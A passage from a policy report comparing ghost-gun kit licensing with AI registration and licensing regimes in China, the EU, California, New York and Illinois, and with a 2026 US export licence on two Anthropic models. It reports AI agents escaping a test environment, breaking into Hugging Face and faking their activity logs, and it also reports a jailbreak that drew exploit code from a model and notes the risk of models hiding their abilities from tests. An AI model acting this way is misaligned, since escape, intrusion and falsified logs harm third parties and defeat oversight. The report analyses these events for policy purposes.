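Most home-made guns that police recovered in the late 2010s came from kits. A kit contained a nearly finished gun, which US law did not then treat as a firearm. Sellers therefore needed no licence, ran no background checks and put no serial numbers on their products. Buyers could finish many kits in under half an hour, according to The Trace (2024). The finished guns became known as ghost guns because police can't trace them to a buyer.

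Kits let people get around the permit laws and background checks described earlier. Maryland has required a permit to buy a handgun since 2013, but police in Baltimore, its largest city, recovered about a dozen ghost guns in 2018 and more than 500 in 2022, according to ABC News. Many of the people carrying them could not have bought a handgun from a dealer. The federal minimum age for doing so is 21. Newman (2025), in *Tracking the Untraceable*, cites Baltimore data for 2023 and early 2024 in which 41% of those arrested with ghost guns were under 21 or were part of a case involving someone who was.

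California has some of the strictest gun laws in the country. It has about an eighth of the US population but accounted for 55% of the ghost guns that police reported to ATF between 2017 and 2021. By 2021 ghost guns had grown to roughly a fifth of the crime guns recovered in the state. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* notes that some of the growth may reflect enforcement of a 2019 state law that required owners to get serial numbers for home-made guns, since police would then have seized guns they used to ignore.

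The table combines ATF's national figures with California justice department counts reproduced in Campus Safety Magazine's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* ATF's totals include conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun, so the third column subtracts them.

| Year | US: all home-made guns and devices | US: without conversion devices | California: ghost guns |
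|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 5,268 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 8,356 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 17,731 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 24,308 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 21,674 | 8,340 |

### A licence for kit sellers

In August 2022 a new ATF rule began to treat many kits as firearms. Companies that sold them needed a federal licence and had to add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers. People could still make a gun at home for their own use, but they could no longer legally buy one of these kits anonymously.

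Sellers and gun-rights groups challenged the rule in court. The Supreme Court let it take effect while the case went on, then upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers", according to the ABA Journal. (The frame or receiver is the main body of a gun, to which the other parts attach.) But kits that take more expertise or special tools to finish may fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, so a company could try to escape it by selling a less complete product.

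The court considered only whether the 1968 act gave ATF the power to make such a rule, not whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule was unconstitutional because it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague for a seller to tell when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm. For now, the decision protects only Defense Distributed, the company that published the Liberator, and members of one gun-rights group, and it covers only some of the company's products, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). But TechSpot reports that it also covers people who join the group in future, so the gap could extend well beyond the company's existing customers.

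### Whether the rule caused the fall

The national total more than doubled in 2021, then rose by 41% in 2022 and 1% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. Without conversion devices, it fell by about 11% in 2023. The 11% figure is approximate because another ATF table classifies fewer of the recovered items as conversion devices.

The true fall may have been larger. ATF was training police to recognise and report ghost guns during these years, so the count should have gone up even if the number of guns had stayed the same. But police forces choose which guns to send for tracing, and ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* cautions that traced guns are not a random sample of those used in crime.

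California's figures are more consistent over time, and they fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023. However, they peaked before the federal rule existed, and the state's own law took effect on 30 June 2022, less than two months before the federal rule. Both required kit sellers to get a licence and check their buyers. Because the two rules are so similar and started in the same summer, no analysis of California alone can separate their effects, though together they explain the fall better than either one does.

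The federal rule's effect is easier to isolate in cities whose states had no law of their own. Pennsylvania had none, and Massachusetts did not pass one until 2024. From 2022 to 2023, ghost gun recoveries fell from 575 to 526 in Philadelphia, from 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh and from 104 to 86 in Boston, according to The Trace. These declines suggest the federal rule had some effect of its own. But Philadelphia had also sued kit sellers, and the figures for Pittsburgh and Boston come from a court filing in which a group of cities defended the rule. Cities where recoveries had risen had less reason to join. In Georgia, which also has no such law, 95.5 WSB's *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta* (2026) suggests the problem was still getting worse four years after the rule began.

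A general decline in crime, without any new law, does not seem enough to explain the fall in ghost gun recoveries. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, points out that Americans have bought fewer guns each year since 2020 and that crime has dropped quickly. But those trends should also have reduced recoveries of ordinary guns, which in California stayed roughly level from 2019 while ghost gun recoveries surged and then declined. This also suggests that most people who could no longer get a kit did not switch to an ordinary gun, or police would have recovered more ordinary guns.

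Much of the effect may have come through a single company. Polymer80 made more than 88% of the ghost guns with an identifiable maker recovered at US crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. By 2024 it had largely shut down, after facing lawsuits and losing much of its market because of the new rule. As in the case of the chemical supplier that US authorities closed in 1995, a single collapse has more than one plausible cause. The lawsuits might have ruined Polymer80 even without the rule, but they would have been harder to win if its products had remained legal to sell without a background check.

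Enforcement was also patchy. The Trace (2025) checked 12 online shops known for selling kits and found that at least four still offered them. A former ATF expert thought those shops were probably breaking the rule. If the four were small, though, most of the supply could still have disappeared.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision did not change what sellers had to do, since the rule was already in force. New York City police seized 304 ghost guns between January and 10 August 2024, 168 in the same period of 2025 and 199 in 2026. According to Kriegstein, the police attribute the decline to their own enforcement, lawsuits against sellers, and laws of 2022 and 2025 that restricted shipments into the city. The large fall in 2025 has too many possible causes to be evidence that the ruling had an effect.

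These figures suggest that federal and state rules licensing kit sellers together probably reduced the number of ghost guns reaching criminals. The federal rule's share of that reduction is unknown. A large drop followed by a small rise in one city is not enough to tell whether the effect will last.

### Printed guns and homicide

Reducing the number of kits may not reduce killings. Newman's paper, a student project at Duke University, compared gun homicide rates before and after nine states adopted ghost gun laws and found a large fall. But six of the nine passed their first such law between October 2021 and June 2022, when US homicide was close to its pandemic peak and about to drop almost everywhere. Newman also expected the availability of ghost guns to have an especially strong effect on the rates for young people and men, but found no evidence that it did. A general decline in violence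 would explain these results at least as well as the laws would.

Known ghost gun killings are also too few for the laws to have had a large effect on homicide. ATF links the ghost guns it traced between 2017 and 2023 to about 1,700 homicide-related offences. More than 100,000 Americans died in gun homicides in those years. Even if the laws had prevented all 1,700, and nobody had used another weapon instead, gun homicides would have fallen by less than 2%. The real number of ghost gun killings must be higher, because police never recover many murder weapons and do not report all those they find, but it would have to be many times higher to account for a large fall in homicide.

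Some makers and buyers may be switching from kits to printers. New York police say they are finding more printed guns, though the total number of ghost guns is below its peak. Everytown, a gun control group, reports the same trend across the cities it surveys, along with a rise in conversion devices, which people can also print. Part of the increase may come from cities only recently starting to count printed guns separately. If the switch is real, the kit rule will become less effective as printers improve, just as US controls on cold medicine lost much of their effect to imports from Mexico.

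### Sellers, published files and model weights

The government could enforce the kit rule against companies. Polymer80 had a factory, customers and money to lose, and each new kit it sold gave the government another chance to enforce the law. Once Defense Distributed had published its files, the government could only ask one of many holders to delete a copy, so the State Department's letter would have been too late even if it had arrived on the second day.

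A company that hosts an AI model is easier to regulate than Polymer80 was, because its customers depend on it every time they use the model. Developers who publish weights are more like Defense Distributed, so a licence would have to apply before release. (Whether hosting sites and cloud companies could help to remove published copies is a question for a later section.)

The encryption and kit cases also suggest that a licence can reduce misuse even when determined people can get round it, because many others will not make the effort. Strong encryption was free from 1991, but most people used whatever came with their browser. Gun designs were free from 2013, but for years criminals mostly bought kits. How far this applies to AI depends on how much harder an open-weight model is to use than a hosted one. Someone with a Liberator file still needed a printer, materials and some patience, whereas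 someone who wants to use an open-weight model may only need to find a website that runs it.

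## Registration duties for AI developers in China, the European Union and US states

Governments have required AI companies to report to them since 2022. China requires companies to file their public AI services with the internet regulator, the European Union requires developers to report their largest models, and California requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will start registers of large developers on 1 January 2027. Of these governments, only China's requires companies to wait for official approval before a launch.

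In the European Union and US states, the duties depend mainly on training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The US states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the main European one.

| | Who has the duties | Does release wait for officials? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public AI services that could sway opinion | Yes, in practice | Suspension of the service |
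| European Union | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states, the fines in the table apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models must still report serious incidents, but face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.

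### China's two filings

*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Chinese company offering a chatbot to the public has to file twice. It files the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service with the regulator's provincial office. The algorithm filing grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The service filing comes from the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which apply to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people.

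Companies that build an app on a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration with the local office. A live product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Customers, rivals and officials can therefore spot a missing number.

Filings in China have grown quickly. The regulator had accepted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). The total was 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 796 by the end of February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Local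 offices had registered 530 apps by then. These figures cover only companies that complied, and they can't be turned into a compliance rate without an official estimate of how many services should have filed.

Digital Policy Alert classes the service filing as a business registration requirement. The filing is closer to a licence if the test is whether the authority can refuse, because the regulator examines the model and the company cannot offer the service to the public until the filing is accepted.

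The examination mainly covers the content of a model's answers. A national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set the basic safety requirements since November 2025. It developed from 2024 technical guidance that listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright. That guidance required at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable, and required the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A model could do well on such a test and still help someone write malware.

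Another Chinese rule probably does more to deter misuse. DLA Piper notes that companies offering "deep synthesis", the generation or alteration of media such as images and speech, must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone number or identity card. The police can then trace a fake video through an account to a person. None of the European or American duties in this section requires such identity checks.

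All of this depends on the model being a hosted service. The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company that only published weights would apparently not have to make the service filing. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek, which publishes its weights but also runs a public chatbot. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home avoids the chatbot's filters and identity checks.

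No study has measured whether China's filing system reduces misuse. Such a study would be difficult because the rules took effect nationwide while the number of users was growing very fast, and researchers have no similar country to compare with China.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets two training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, puts the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. Developers of models above it must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will.

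A developer that files a notification must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for those reports. CSIS lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from preparing the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model or if it counts as a systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties as the developer of a hosted one.

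The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can release a model without permission, so the system resembles the negative licensing that Britain used for estate agents.

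Four months is too short for a contested case to have gone from a request for documents to a fine, so the enforcement record can't yet show how well developers comply. Outsiders will eventually be able to check compliance roughly by comparing the list of systemic-risk models that the act requires the Commission to publish with independent counts of large models. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI knew of about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026. If the official list were much shorter, some developers would probably have failed to notify the Commission. This comparison would measure only compliance, and no study has estimated the act's effect on misuse.

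### California's safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a "frontier AI framework", but does not create a register. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, according to National Law Review. All developers above the compute threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

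The law lets each company decide what goes in its safety plan. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The Midas Project, Johnston's group, made the first prominent allegation of a violation of California's AI safety law in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's plan called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived people or sabotaged research, and that the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards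 were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

A company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, and the state then has to prove that an ambiguous sentence had only one meaning. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

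That summer, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to, so this was not misuse, but one might expect an incident law to cover it. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

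The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident that count under SB 53. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if there is a death or injury, and a third kind requires that a catastrophe has happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which comes close to this fourth kind, but the deception must also materially increase the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

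California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026 under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Penalties under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, which suggests that the state's lawyers doubted SB 53 covered much of the conduct. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

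If the complaint is right, the public had heard of at most a third of these incidents. That figure is the closest thing to a reporting rate for any AI developer, but it doesn't measure compliance, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them.

The state has few ways to find out more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, so officials must rely on journalists and whistleblowers. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is due in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

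Supporters can answer that SB 53 was meant mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policies. By that standard, the missing incident reports are a more serious failing than the lack of any measured effect on misuse.

### New York's and Illinois's registers of developers

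Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement, much closer to California's SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and adds a register, which California lacks.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years. The regulator will publish the list of companies. The section gives officials no power to reject a company as unsafe, although its wording sounds like a licence.

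A developer that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. That is 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file. Developers will file mainly because of pressure from lawyers and investors, and because it would be embarrassing to be missing from a very short list.

The register will list companies, not their models. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must separately publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. It can therefore publish both at once, which leaves officials no time to object before the release.

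Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements there too. The law also requires a yearly outside audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to do so. An audit would address the complaint that nobody checks whether companies follow their plans. But the duties to publish a plan and have it audited do not start until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

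### How much misuse the state laws cover

The state laws are aimed at catastrophes, so most misuse falls outside them. New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's definition is similar. Using a chatbot to steal $10 million from pensioners would fall far below the threshold, as would making fake nude pictures.

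Even some very large attacks may not be covered. In New York's text, the risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A hacker who directs a model step by step is arguably providing oversight, so the clause seems not to cover the most obvious kind of AI-assisted hacking. The share of misuse the rule covers, c in the first section's formula, is high for weapons and close to zero for nearly everything else.

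The definition also partly accounts for whether people could get the same information elsewhere. It excludes risks from a model merely giving out information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore argue that the same information is on Wikipedia, but not that a free open-weight model would give the same answer. This stops developers from using one another's models as an excuse, but someone planning an attack can still use any available model.

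The share of misuse these laws block (b) is harder to judge. The New York legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily. The laws make it riskier to abandon or break those plans, which could matter when competition is fierce. No study has compared misuse before and after January 2026, and such a comparison would probably show little difference even if the law worked as intended, because the companies' safeguards were mostly in place beforehand.

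### Models below the compute threshold

A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, and small firms know they are exempt. But it is a poor measure of danger because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training efficiency.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, shows the problem. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight in use, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The model underneath R1 uses about 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

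6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The further training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. The total is about a third of the EU's upper threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet R1 roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI then offered the public on many mathematics and coding tests. Based on the threshold alone, its developer would not have had to notify the Commission, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have covered it.

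The compute threshold greatly affects how many models are covered. Epoch AI placed about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, but only three of them above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, because developers seldom publish their compute. For instance, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex complied with SB 53, although it is not one of the three. Regulators have the same difficulty, so they will mostly have to trust a developer that says it is below the threshold.

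Distillation makes it easier for developers to stay below compute thresholds. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill for a small fraction of the compute. DeepSeek published several distilled versions of R1, some small enough to run on a home computer. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to make, but the final text dropped them. CSIS doubts that naming distillation in the law would have solved the problem, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

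The thresholds also tend to exclude people who alter a model. In New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. A person who downloads an open-weight model above the threshold and trains away its refusals uses a tiny fraction of that compute, and so appears to have no duties. European Commission guidance similarly treats someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the changes use more than about a third of the original compute. This is a serious gap for preventing misuse, because a criminal would want the version without safeguards.

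In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. An early draft of SB 53 had a weaker version that let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval. Designation works reasonably well for a hosted model, because its developer can add safeguards afterwards, but officials may not learn how capable an open-weight model is until people have downloaded it.

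## The US licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026 and the review that followed

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to register or obtain a licence. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to require Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all its customers. The requirement lasted 18 days and is probably the closest any government outside China has come to testing a licence on a frontier model.

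### The executive order of 2 June

According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking prompted President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a voluntary plan. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

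The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The public might wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first.

Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The Center for American Progress sees the events of the next two weeks as starkly contradicting this clause. Legally, though, the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department already had power over exports.

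### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

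According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and that it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic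 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same evening that it was disabling both models for everyone.

Officials have given more than one reason for the order. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A senior official speaking to Fox Business blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials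 also worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

Each concern would normally call for a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a flaw in Fable by improving its classifiers, and could revoke a risky partner's access to Mythos. The letter instead cut off every foreign user of both models.

### Whether using a model is an export

US export law lets the department privately tell a company by letter that certain sales need a licence, and it has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually concern particular customers in China, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

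The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for applying a rule about particular countries to people from all countries.

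The bigger departure was to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. An export normally involves transferring something, such as a chip, a file or technical knowledge. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided those users did not receive the code or technology behind it. Companies have relied on that advice since, and it was still on the department's website in June.

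Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have that power, though the bill's sponsors may only have wanted to remove doubt. If Mayer Brown is right, existing export law does not cover hosted models, which a government can control most easily.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act and deprived it of a model it had a contract to use, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also claimed that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). It dropped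 the case once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Similarly, the government loosened its encryption rules before the appeal court could rehear Bernstein's case.

Members of Congress got a few answers. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act.

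Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the order, because a letter of this kind does not need such a review (S&P Global (2026)). Commerce could therefore impose the requirement on its own. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have examined the application.

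### How the models came back

Lutnick allowed Mythos to return first. In a second letter, on 26 June, he let more than 100 US institutions use it, including large companies and government agencies, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. But he kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable remained unavailable until the department withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

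| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | General public | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | Approved US institutions, with more partners to follow | General public | Limited preview |
| 8 July | As before | General public | Cleared for broad release |

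The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one with more. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted classifiers. For those few days the scheme worked like a licence for users, with the list as its register.

Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The reported conditions include no measurable standard, so the department has wide discretion in judging whether Anthropic is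 meeting them.

Anthropic made slightly more specific commitments, promising to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but wrongly flags harmless programming requests more often.

### OpenAI's limited release

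OpenAI avoided a formal order by agreeing to a request to limit its release of GPT-5.6. After showing the model to officials for about a month, OpenAI released it on 26 June to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned a general launch that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it called the limited preview a "short-term step" and objected that such a process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

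No law required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. His answer is stronger evidence of a licence in practice than any critic's argument, because he runs the controls. If the test of a licence is whether an authority can refuse permission, the review of GPT-5.6 was at least close to one.

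### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so almost everything the public knows about it comes from people briefed on the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source (the weights are not public), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria. The developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible, which helps a review of misuse because reviewers can test the safeguards that users will face.

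Officials from several agencies carry out the review and keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. The framework apparently also limits access by the developer's own staff during the review (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The public does not know what score on the classified hacking test makes a model "covered", or who qualifies as a trusted partner.

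Open-weight models are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported this too, and according to Axios the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials told companies that they might add open-weight models later (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). Until they do, a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The exemption also takes in the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer. (The next two sections discuss open-weight models and whether a licence could cover them.)

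Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because a developer that saw the test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, but knowing who decides and how long they have would not help it cheat.

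Secrecy also favours large companies. Officials briefed only a handful of firms, and smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models with apparent government approval. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

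The Commerce Department addressed remote access again in November, this time in a public rule. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers access to chips, not models, so it leaves open whether a foreigner's use of a chatbot is an export.

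### How much misuse the order prevented

The order was easy to enforce. After one letter to one company, a leading model was unavailable worldwide within an evening. Defense Distributed obeyed its order just as quickly, but people had already copied its gun designs, whereas Fable's users had no copy of the model to keep. In the formula from the first section, b (the share of covered misuse that a rule blocks) was close to 1 for these two models.

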